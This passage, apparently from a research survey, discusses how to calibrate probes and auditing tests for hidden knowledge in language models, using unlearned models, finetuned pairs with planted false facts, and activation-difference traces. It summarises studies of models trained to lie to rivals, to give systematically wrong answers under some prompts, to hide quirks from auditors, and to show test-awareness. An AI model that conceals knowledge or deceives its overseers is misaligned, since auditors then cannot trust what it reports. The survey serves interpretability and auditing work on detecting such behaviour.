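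Six methods, three learning rates and up to three seeds produced 234 unlearned models. In 64 of these, accuracy on the retained questions fell below 70 percent. Of the remaining 170 models, 132 ended up closer than the original model to the reference model's accuracy on the two sets of questions. Only 11 of the 170 were closer to the reference model in their activations, by at most 2.2 percent. The other 159 were further away, by a median of 13 to 31 percent depending on the model and the questions.

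The distance to the reference can grow even if unlearning does not push a model away from it. If the original model's activations are at distance d from the reference and a method moves them a distance s at right angles to the direction of the reference, the new distance is √(d² + s²), which is always greater than d. A move slightly longer than half of d would increase the distance by 13 percent, and a move of 0.85d would increase it by 31 percent. The medians are therefore about what one would expect from changes unrelated to the reference. Khan and colleagues caution that activation distance grows with the size of the edit. They also trained only one reference in each setting, so they could not measure how far apart two such references would be.

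A negative control is easy to mislabel. The originals answered 95 to 100 percent of the forget questions correctly, but the references answered 77 to 82 percent. Khan and colleagues explain that a model can infer some answers from the retained data. A researcher who assumed that the reference lacked all 100 answers would be wrong about most of them. Only about 20 questions separate the two models, so a probe calibrated on them would have very wide error bars.

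Duplicate questions could have made the reference even worse. One of the benchmarks has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options in another order. A random split would have left copies of about half of the forget questions in the retain set, so the reference would have trained on them. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates before splitting the data.

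They also checked whether unlearned models could answer the forgotten questions when the options appeared in a different order. The main experiment showed no sign of hidden knowledge, but the LLaVA and BakLLaVA models that made up most of it had mainly memorised the questions in their original form. The researchers also trained LLaVA on several orders so that it learned the content. On one benchmark, the unlearned models then correctly answered 25 percent of the questions they had got wrong in the original order, compared with 6 percent for the reference. On the other benchmark, the figures were 9 and 7 percent. This extra experiment used one model and one seed, so it shows only that knowledge can remain after a model stops giving the answer.

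Khan and colleagues suggest that finetuned knowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, their experiment gave the unlearning methods an easier task, yet the methods still did not reproduce the reference model's activations.

Cosma and Finke also tested a small text-only language model on medical transcripts. They detected almost no memorisation before unlearning, but after they tried to make the model unlearn 5 percent of the documents, their similarity measure was −0.048 with one method and +0.033 with another. These values are much further from zero than those for the tabular data and have opposite signs, which suggests that they reflect side effects of the methods more than leftover knowledge.

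Text-only benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE judge unlearning by several aspects of a model's behaviour, according to Khan and colleagues. Even if an unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the data, its internals may differ. To test for such differences, researchers could finetune one copy of a base model on a set of invented biographies and several other copies, with different seeds, on the same set without half of the people. They could then unlearn those people from the first copy and run the same probe on every model. The spread of results among the copies that never saw those people would show how much difference to expect when the knowledge is absent.

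### Errors in the false-positive rate

Suppose a researcher uses an unlearned model as the negative control for a probe. If the model still has some of the facts, the probe is right to flag them, but the researcher counts each one as a false positive. Let r be the share of facts that remain, s the probe's sensitivity and f its real false-positive rate. The apparent false-positive rate is

r × s + (1 − r) × f

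If an unlearned model retains 30 percent of the facts but is assumed to know none of them, a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a real false-positive rate of 5 percent will appear to have a false-positive rate of 27.5 percent.

The researcher might then raise the threshold until the probe flags only 5 percent of facts in the unlearned model, which makes the problem worse. The table is based on the assumptions that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and that facts left over after unlearning score as highly as facts in the original model.

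| Facts remaining | Apparent false-positive rate | Sensitivity after raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 10% |

When 30 percent of the facts remain, a good probe appears to miss five facts in six. Researchers could correct for this if they knew r, but measuring r requires a reliable test for hidden knowledge, which is what they are trying to calibrate.

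Noise from the unlearning method causes the opposite error when a test compares the two models' activations. A clear example is RMU, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 to suppress hazardous knowledge in language models. It trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous topics and leave them unchanged on others. An informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), compared one such model with its original and found that, from the layer RMU targets onwards, their activations differed greatly. According to the note, some of the knowledge was still in the model, masked by the noise, and some was no longer accessible.

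Almost any comparison of activations would tell these two models apart on hazardous topics. A researcher who treated them as a matched pair might conclude that the test was extremely sensitive to hazardous knowledge, when in fact it was detecting the noise. The same test could fail on a pair in which one model had never learned the subject.

Researchers could measure this error by applying the unlearning method to facts the original model never learned, such as biographies of invented people that were not in its training data. The original and the altered copy would then be a null pair for those facts, and any false positives would come from the unlearning method. Cosma and Finke's image classifiers come close to this design, and some unlearning methods changed them a lot.

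### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. An unlearned model can be the teacher for a student that starts from random weights. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's activations without affecting its outputs, as in Yong and colleagues' proof, then has no direct way to reach the student, so in principle the student should lack this kind of leftover knowledge.

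That argument depends on the starting weights. Cosma and Finke tested Bad Teacher, an unlearning method in which a student model learns to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. In their version, the student started as a copy of the original model, so it could keep whatever the new training did not overwrite. At all three fractions, its forgotten records still matched the reference slightly less well than its retained records did.

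Even a student that starts from random weights may differ from a model that never saw the data. The student learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which can slightly favour a forgotten answer even if the teacher never gives it. The text used for distillation may also contain the target facts, which raises all the difficulties of filtering again. If unlearning damaged the teacher's knowledge of related subjects, the student will probably be weaker on those subjects too.

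A fresh student is also a poor match for the original, because the two networks would not share internal coordinates. It would be fairer to distil both the original and the unlearned model into students that start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order. The two students would form the matched pair if direct questions confirmed that the original's student had learned the target facts. Training both students could use much of the compute that unlearning was meant to save, and researchers would still need a retrained reference, at least on a small scale, to show that the unlearned model's student lacked the knowledge.

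### Unlearned models as controls for suppressed knowledge

An auditor may have to examine a model that does not answer questions about a dangerous subject, either because it lacks the knowledge or because later training suppressed it. An ordinary model trained on the subject answers freely, so testing a probe on it does not show whether the probe can detect suppressed knowledge. Testing the probe on an unlearned model can show this, if a separate check confirms that the model still has the knowledge.

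Testing an unlearned model for leftover knowledge requires a reference model that never saw the data, because even a model without the knowledge will sometimes answer correctly or learn the subject quickly. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the reference model recovered 6 percent of the answers it had got wrong, while the unlearned models recovered 25 percent. The difference suggests that roughly three quarters of the unlearned models' recovered answers came from leftover knowledge. A probe that can detect suppressed knowledge should score higher on the recovered questions than on those the models got wrong in every option order.

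Relearning speed is another check. Yong and colleagues retrained their networks on five pictures of the forgotten class. The networks unlearned with SSD reached 90 percent accuracy on the class after 25 to 35 passes, while seven of the ten reference networks needed 44 to 48 passes and the other three never did. SSD evidently left something that made the class easier to learn. The networks unlearned with SCRUB relearned the class in four or five passes but lost all accuracy on the other classes, so fast relearning is convincing evidence of leftover knowledge only if the network stays accurate on the other classes.

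Researchers can also vary the strength of unlearning. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, most methods barely changed the model at the lowest learning rate, and most badly damaged it at the highest. A series of models between these extremes would show how much suppression stops a probe from detecting the knowledge. If the probe's score falls to the reference model's level but the unlearned model still relearns the facts unusually quickly, the probe fails to detect suppressed knowledge. Researchers should also test the same models on retained facts, because a drop in those scores as well would suggest general damage.

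The *Deep Ignorance* release would allow a version of this comparison in language models. Its unfiltered models with safeguards added after training could serve as the cases of suppressed knowledge, and its filtered models could be used to measure the false-positive rate.

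## Finetuned pairs and the traces they leave in activation differences

The matched pair that takes the least compute to make is a finished model and a copy of it finetuned on documents about an invented fact. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, finetuned most of their 1-billion-parameter models in about half an hour each on one graphics processor.

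The original model is a better negative control than an unlearned model, because it never had the invented fact. The exposed model is less reliable as a control, because training on thousands of documents about one subject also changes it in other ways, and a test may respond to those changes.

### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

Wang and colleagues described synthetic document finetuning in 2025. The method trains the target model to predict generated documents as if they were more pretraining text. Minder and colleagues used it for most of the models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

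For each fact, Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. One set contains false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450 degrees. Another is written as if Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they actually rejected.

The planting succeeds if the model answers as though the false fact were true. Minder and colleagues averaged three checks from Wang and colleagues. The model chooses between the true and the false version in a multiple-choice question, answers an open question that another model grades, and judges which version is more likely after reading a description of both. All three use only the model's answers, so they are independent of the internal test that the pair will calibrate.

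Passing these checks does not prove that the model holds the planted fact the way it holds its other knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models applied planted facts to related questions, kept to them when challenged, and represented them internally like real knowledge. They concluded that synthetic document finetuning often, but not always, produces genuine beliefs. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that measurement is the central problem because models have loose tendencies to act on a claim rather than clear-cut beliefs.

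The training can also change unrelated beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its answers on control statements as well as on the planted fact and its consequences. An 8-billion-parameter model's answers on the control statements changed less, but it did not always extend the planted fact to related beliefs. Researchers should therefore test both models in a finetuned pair on facts that the training documents never mention.

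### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

Minder and colleagues measured how narrow finetuning shifts activations on unrelated text by running the original and finetuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the middle-layer activation difference over the samples. Averaging removes most sample-specific differences and leaves what finetuning adds to all the samples. A model also has very little context at the first few tokens, so a signal about baking there is very unlikely to come from the input.

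The result is five lists of numbers, which Minder and colleagues interpreted with a set of techniques called the Activation Difference Lens. One technique, the logit lens, feeds the mean difference through the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. This treats a middle-layer activation as if it had the same form as a last-layer activation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) offers a variant that first estimates how a shift in the middle layer's activations would change those in the last layer.

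A second technique, Patchscope, usually gave clearer results. The finetuned model receives a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, Minder and colleagues replace the model's activation with a scaled copy of the mean difference. The model tends to continue the repetition, so its next-token predictions show which words the difference resembles. The words in the prompt affect the result, so they used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly in all of them. For one model trained on the false baking advice, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

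The third technique, steering, adds a scaled copy of the mean difference to the activation at every position while the finetuned model writes. The scale is as large as possible while the text remains coherent. One of the finetuned models had acquired a bias toward cats from training on number sequences alone. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

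Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model and the kind of training. The steered answers resembled the finetuning documents much more closely than unsteered ones.

### Identifying the training of 33 models

Minder and colleagues measured how informative these readings are by giving them to an agent, a language model that had to work out what another model had been finetuned on. They tested it on 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had false facts planted with synthetic documents. The rest included models trained on harmful advice and models trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

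The agent saw the tokens and the steered answers, and in some runs could also prompt the original and finetuned models. Baseline agents could only prompt the two models. Another language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
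| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91 percent figure is for identifying the broad objective. For a planted fact, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades require identifying the particular false claims. The activation differences therefore revealed the subject of the documents much more reliably than the facts in them.

Every model in the comparison had undergone narrow finetuning, so these percentages also come without a false-positive rate, which would measure how often the agent confidently describes a planted subject in a null pair.

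The trace was still detectable when the two models were poorly matched. Minder and colleagues compared finetuned chat models with their base models, which have had only pretraining. The activation difference therefore also included the effects of the extensive training that teaches chat models to follow instructions and hold conversations. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

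### Overfitting to a single subject

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. If all 40,000 training documents are about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing "cake" from the first token onwards, whatever the text is about. This would not help in ordinary pretraining, because the next document could be about anything.

They tested this explanation by removing the trace from the finetuned model. They ran both models on the same text and replaced part of the finetuned model's activation with the corresponding part of the original's:

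h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_finetuned

The projection P keeps only the component along the mean difference, and I − P keeps everything else. If the trace results from overfitting, removing it should make the finetuned model worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

The test needs a baseline, because replacing part of an activation could do harm whatever the direction. Minder and colleagues used 64 baseline directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Because the model produced both activations, their difference probably lies along directions that it uses. A random direction would be too easy a comparison, since the model may make almost no use of it.

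In all three models that Minder and colleagues tested, removing the trace worsened predictions on the synthetic documents much more than the baseline replacements did. On ordinary text, removing it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as the overfitting account implies. It made the Gemma model's predictions slightly worse, but about as much as the baseline replacements did. The researchers attribute this to finetuning having changed Gemma so much that replacing any part of its activations was disruptive. The experiment is good evidence that the trace helps the models predict the synthetic documents, though the researchers say the mechanism remains unclear.

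*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar always-present signal. The researchers applied a model trained to describe activations in words to the activation differences between secret-word models and their originals. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the text is the same whatever the user asks.

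### Fainter traces after broader training

Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis on three pairs of base and chat models. Neither the relevance of the tokens nor the content of the steered text differed clearly from the baselines. The only exception was one position in a Qwen model, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases, such as "on the basis of", as relevant to chat.

Chat training covers many subjects, so a search for words about one subject was less likely to succeed. Minder and colleagues also lacked the real chat data and used a public dataset instead.

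Three models finetuned to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images are an intermediate case, because each was trained on data that was more varied than the synthetic documents but still belonged to one field. The trace was almost absent, although the agent could sometimes still describe the training. Together, the results suggest that the trace weakens as the training data becomes more varied.

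### How the trace distorts a calibration

A test that detects the finetuning instead of the fact will look more sensitive to knowledge from pretraining than it is. The earlier invented example, where the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.9, shows how large the error could be. The score difference D had a standard deviation of 0.447, and the threshold was 0.736. Suppose knowing a fact raises D by 0.5, and narrow finetuning on any subject raises it by another 1.0.

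| Exposed model | Average D | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly finetuned on the fact | 1.5 | 96% |
| Learned the fact in pretraining | 0.5 | 30% |
| Narrowly finetuned on something else | 1.0 | 72% |

A researcher who measured only the first case would report 96 percent sensitivity for a test that misses seven in ten facts learned in pretraining. Null pairs that differ only in random seed would not reveal the mistake, because neither model has been narrowly finetuned.

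The size of the error depends on the test. A method that reads activations on unrelated text is the most affected, because finetuning leaves a trace in those activations. A probe that compares true and false statements about the planted fact might be less affected, since a shift common to both statements cancels out.

### Mixing in unrelated text

One remedy is to make the finetuning less narrow. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web samples, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, steering results were close to the baseline for all three models, although some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

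Mixing sometimes weakened the planted fact too. In the Llama model, 4,000 samples reduced the trace to the baseline, but the false-fact score also fell. The other two models lost much less of the fact. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the fact. Researchers who compare mixed and unmixed pairs therefore need to measure how well each exposed model learned the fact, because a weaker trace may only mean that the model learned it less well.

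Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while the model still learns the target. They caution that other artefacts of narrow finetuning may remain after mixing.

*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the finetuning subject in the differences between two models' next-token scores. It outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts pretraining text to one part finetuning text. A weak reading from the Activation Difference Lens on a mixed pair therefore does not show that the trace is gone.

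Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

They then tried to detect the quirks with several methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder for the oracle to detect in two of eight comparisons and substantially easier in two, with little difference in the other four. These results may differ from those of the earlier mixing experiment partly because of this matching, since Minder and colleagues held the number of synthetic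 documents fixed and let the strength of the planted fact vary. But the two studies also used different detection methods and mostly different kinds of training data, so the cause is uncertain.

The results depended heavily on the training method. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last layer of the submarine models, the average probability on submarine-related tokens ranged from 0.034 to 0.687, even though the models mentioned submarines about equally often. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only on the cake models, whose quirk was generally hard to detect. Repeating one training method with several seeds would therefore make a calibration look far more certain than it is.

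The lowest value came from a model that acquired the quirk during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a normal stage of its training in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers planted the quirk by altering some of the DPO data. Quirks planted this way were often among the hardest to detect.

The researchers also tried distillation, which needed fewer resources. They trained a fresh "student" model on the written answers of a model that already had the quirk. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3 percent of cases for these students, compared with 41.1 percent for directly trained models of the same architecture. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the student avoids the unnatural style of the original finetuning data. For calibration, a student and the clean model it started from would make a finetuned pair with less of that style.

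*How to train your model organism* (2026) contradicts the advice on mixing, at least for chat data. It recommends leaving chat data out, using DPO, and merging the finetuned weights partway back towards the original model's. Its evidence comes from models trained on medical questions, and the link it reports between realism and audit results is only a correlation.

None of these methods shows how a test would perform on knowledge from ordinary pretraining. Quirks that are harder to detect are useful test cases, but they may be hard to detect for reasons that do not apply to pretraining. Running the same test on passages planted during pretraining, as in Hubble, would check this directly.

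### A partner trained on a different subject

Another remedy is to finetune the unexposed model too, on equally narrow documents about a different subject. The two sets of documents should match in number, length and repetitiveness, and come from the same generator. The training settings should also match, and the researcher should ask both models direct questions to confirm that each learned its own subject about equally well.

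In the invented example, the partner's average score is 1.0 higher than the original's, so using the partner as the unexposed model lowers the average D from 1.5 to 0.5. If the noise stays the same, the measured sensitivity falls from 96 percent to 30 percent, which is the correct figure for facts learned in pretraining.

A partner on a different subject does not remove everything unwanted. Suppose the mean activation difference is the sum of a general effect of narrow finetuning (c), an effect of the subject (t) and an effect of the specific fact (f). For a model trained on false baking facts and a partner trained on the Kansas vote, subtracting one difference from the other gives

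(c + t_cake + f_cake) − (c + t_Kansas + f_Kansas) = (t_cake − t_Kansas) + (f_cake − f_Kansas)

The general effect is gone, but the overfitted signal for cakes remains. A test could separate the two models perfectly by detecting that signal on unrelated text, without detecting any baking fact.

To remove the effect of the subject, a researcher needs another partner, trained on baking documents that give the correct temperature and advice. Both models would then have read 40,000 documents about cakes, so most of the remaining difference should come from the false claims. This partner suits a test for a particular fact. The Kansas partner is better for testing familiarity with a subject, because using the baking partner would remove the difference that such a test is meant to measure.

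A brief search found no study that used a different-subject partner as the unexposed model when calibrating a test, but several use parts of this design. Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor by applying the judge for one quirk to models with the other quirks. At a middle layer, the logit lens gave a signal above this floor only for the submarine models. Without the floor, the readings for the other two quirks might have been mistaken for weak detections.

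In another comparison, a model that had received a similar amount of ordinary preference training replaced the original model. Results from the oracle and from steering were often similar, but the logit lens results changed widely. Using this reference model controls for the amount of further training but not for how narrow that training was.

The secret-word models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used are closer to true matched pairs. Each of four original models has 20 finetuned versions, which learned the same game but each with a different secret word. The game alone cannot explain a description that names the right word, because the other 19 versions learned the same game. The share of descriptions that name another model's word would give a false-positive rate for the readout.

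The models with planted facts from Minder and colleagues have the same structure. They made five copies of each of four models and planted a different fact in each copy, using the same document pipeline, so any two copies of the same model are partners. This gives ten pairings per model and 40 in all, though far fewer are independent because each copy appears in four pairings. A researcher could take the copy trained on the baking facts and the copy trained on the Kansas vote, test each for both topics, and apply the difference-in-differences formula to the four results without any new training.

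## Probes run on both members of a pair

Running the same probe on both members of a pair shows how much of its accuracy comes from the target knowledge and how much from other things, such as clues in the wording of the test.

### Calibrating a probe step by step

Suppose a pair differs in the biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, the researcher writes a true statement with the birthplace from the biography and a false one with another city. The calibration then has four steps:

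1. Divide the people at random into a fitting group and a test group, keeping both statements about a person together.
2. Record the exposed model's activations on the fitting group's statements, and fit a linear probe to score true statements above false ones. Use only this group to choose the layer.
3. Run the probe on the test group. Count it as correct about a person if it gives the true statement the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.
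4. Repeat the test in the unexposed model with the same statements, and subtract that accuracy from the first one.

The split in step 1 matters because a probe can learn the labels of particular texts. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to separate one memorised text from one control text was 100 percent accurate on every model tested, because it had learned the tokens. The paper therefore tests its probes only on texts that were not used to fit them. *Inside-Out* (2025), which fits probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, filtered its 2,000 training questions so that they shared no facts with the test questions. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance, so a shortage of training examples was probably not limiting the probe. An auditor should also check how the probe performs with fewer training examples before attributing a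 low score to the model.

### Accuracy in the unexposed model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probe classifies 85 percent of the test group correctly in the exposed model and 70 percent in the unexposed one. The unexposed model never trained on the biographies, so its 20 points above chance must come from something else. Most likely, the true city suits the person's name more often than the false one does. Only the 15-point gap between the models is evidence that the probe detects the target knowledge.

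If the probe reads a share p of the facts from the model's knowledge and falls back on the wording for the rest, then

0.85 = p + (1 − p) × 0.70

and p is 0.5. A researcher who had no unexposed model and used 50 percent as the baseline would calculate 0.7.

These two accuracies do not determine the probe's sensitivity. To decide whether each fact is present, the researcher needs a threshold for the margin, which is the true statement's score minus the false one's. Suppose only 5 percent of facts exceed the threshold in the unexposed model. If exposure gives half of the facts a very large margin and leaves the other margins unchanged, the probe flags slightly more than half of the facts in the exposed model. It flags far fewer if exposure instead raises every margin by the same small amount. If the margins follow normal distributions with equal spread, they average 0.52 standard deviations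 in the unexposed model and 1.04 in the exposed one. The threshold is then 2.17 standard deviations, and the probe flags only 13 percent of the facts. Researchers should therefore report the margins as well as the accuracies.

Wording alone can account for a probe's entire score. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem had trained to detect whether a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The probe was 95.1 percent accurate, but a classifier that used only word counts from the same sentences reached 96.5 percent. The classifier's most predictive words included "test" and "hypothetical".

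The baseline was also high in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which fitted probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions in five models. Before finetuning, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.725 to 0.838. Finetuning on incorrect answers raised this by 0.162 to 0.275. Since the AUROC cannot exceed 1, at least 45 percent of the final separation above chance was present before finetuning. According to the paper, the gain may partly reflect other signatures of finetuning.

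The unexposed model's score may also partly reflect real knowledge. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, as a negative control for a test based on outputs. The test still detected some passages, but they were famous quotations that Phi 4 had probably learned from websites. If the unexposed model has learned some of the target facts from such sources, subtracting its accuracy makes the probe look weaker than it is.

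### A floor from random weights

Training a probe on a copy of the model with random weights can help explain the unexposed model's 70 percent. The copy has learned nothing about language or the world, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a probe can learn from the wording.

Suppose a probe fitted to this copy reaches 55 percent. The wording and the fitting then account for about 5 points above chance. The next 15 points come from ordinary training, which teaches a model things like which names are common in which countries. The last 15 points, the gap between the unexposed and exposed models, come from the target knowledge. The division is approximate, because the same statement can be easy to classify for several reasons.

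*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) measured such a floor by fitting four kinds of probe to layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights. The probes evidently could not learn the distinction without a trained model. That floor applies only to those statements, and a set with stronger clues in its wording could have a higher one.

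### One probe for both models or one for each

In step 4, the researcher can transfer the exposed model's probe to the unexposed model unchanged, or fit a new probe there.

A probe trained on one model works on the other only if both represent the property along similar directions. Under simple assumptions, if the directions differ by an angle θ, the separation between the two classes is multiplied by cos θ. An angle of 30 degrees leaves 87 percent of the separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. Separately trained models generally do not share internal coordinates, so the angle may be close to 90 degrees. The probe would then perform at chance even if both models have the knowledge.

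Finetuning usually changes the directions much less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and transferred each probe to two finetuned successors. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set. These probes classify requests rather than detect knowledge, but the same method could check a finetuned pair.

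A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUROC is stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled successors. A researcher who transfers a probe between members of a matched pair could mistake such a shift for a difference in knowledge.

A transferred probe can also make the unexposed model seem to know less than it does, since the probe may fail just because that model's representations are rotated relative to the exposed model's. Researchers can check for this by testing the transferred probe on facts both models know. If the probe separates true from false statements about capital cities in both models, for example, its failure on the biographies is better evidence that the unexposed model does not know them.

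If a new probe is fitted in each model, the models don't need to share directions, but each probe learns something about the task from its labels. In the image experiments described earlier, a new probe identified 45 percent of pictures from a class that the network had never trained on. With biographies, a new probe could learn from the fitting group that Peruvian names go with Lima and use this on the test group. A control task can measure how easily a probe learns arbitrary labels, but it would not reveal this kind of clue.

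*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much results from the two designs can differ. A model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu ran one Llama model with 14 different system prompts, so the weights were identical. He fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each prompt and tested it on the rival trials, where AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted with a fifteenth prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986.

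A researcher who used only new probes might have concluded that some prompts made the model lose track of the bit. Reusing a probe unchanged can also mislead. When Jayabahu transferred probes to a version of the game in which a Gemma model had to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

For a finetuned pair, it is safest to report results from both the transferred probe and a new one. There is good evidence that the unexposed model doesn't know the target facts if the transferred probe fails on them but works on shared facts, and the new probe does no better than the wording baseline. For models pretrained separately, only new probes are likely to be useful, so the wording and random-weight baselines matter more.

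### Probes before and after training on false facts

An informal experiment transferred probes between Llama-3 models before and after training on false facts. The experimenter fitted the probes to true and false statements, such as Spanish-English translations, and measured the model's belief by the probes' output, from 0 to 1. For a false claim about cake baking, the output rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Counting only outputs above 0.5 as belief would have missed the large change in the 8-billion-parameter model.

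Control beliefs also shifted, mainly in the smaller model, so a researcher using that pair would have to subtract this shift, as in the difference-in-differences design. That correction would be imprecise because there are only 20 control statements for each false fact.

Training also made the probe worse at separating plain truths from falsehoods. In the larger model, the average gap between its outputs for the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Fitting new probes did not remove the effect, so rotation does not explain it. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.88 and 0.89, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75. The false content may therefore be only part of the cause.

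Slocum and colleagues tested whether a probe could distinguish planted false facts from real knowledge. They fitted probes to 200 true and false answers on general subjects and applied them to edited versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a planted fact as a success if the probe classified the false version as true and the original version as false. Finetuning on synthetic documents usually succeeded, except with the most obviously false facts.

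Stating the false fact in a persuasive prompt often produced a positive result on the truth probe too. The prompted model had the same weights as the original, so no training had stored the fact in it. A positive result alone therefore does not show that a model has learned anything, because the information may be only in the prompt.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one 8-billion-parameter model, and included 20 real facts they had not planted for comparison. They fitted probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most planted falsehoods as false but missed the most plausible ones, namely all of the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set earlier.

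Plausible planted facts are therefore the better choice for an exposed model used to calibrate a truth probe. The model may represent an implausible fact, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, differently from ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues point out that this difference need not mean disbelief, since the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have picked that up. The probe's failure to separate the plausible facts from real ones is itself an empty probe result, and a probe fitted on more than 59 subjects might separate them.

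### When a model's answers and knowledge differ

Before most of this work, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose answers could be made to differ from their knowledge. They finetuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and, when it mentioned "Bob", to make a systematic error, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

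Probes fitted only on Alice's prompts were tested on Bob's, and the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. Here 0 percent means that a probe does no better than one fitted to Bob's answers, and 100 percent means that it does as well as one fitted to the truth in Alice's contexts. When the probes were fitted on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the best method recovered 75 percent. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer.

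These models are not matched pairs, since each one has the knowledge under both names. They can be used to test how well a probe detects knowledge that a model's answers contradict, but not to measure the probe's false-positive rate on models that lack the knowledge. Mallen and colleagues also tried probes with random weights, choosing only which end of the scale meant "true". Some of these separated true from false fairly well, so zero is the wrong baseline for the 89 percent figure.

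Jayabahu returned to the problem in a Gemma model trained by reward to answer falsely to every rival. At the last layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. That could look as though the model had suppressed the truth. But on ally trials the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the fitting labels do not determine which of them the probe tracks. On rival trials they are opposites, and the two AUROCs must add up to 1:

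AUROC for expected answer = 1 − AUROC for true bit

The same probes therefore scored 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit, but they had about twice as many examples and the prompt stated the bit, so the result shows only that the information was still readable. Researchers calibrating a probe for concealed knowledge should include cases where the truth and the model's answer differ, because otherwise the probe may detect the answer instead.

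### Knowledge that a linear probe misses

A model can contain information that no linear probe at a given layer can read. For example, if a fact is true when exactly one of two features is active, no weighted sum of those features separates the true cases from the false ones, even though the rule is simple.

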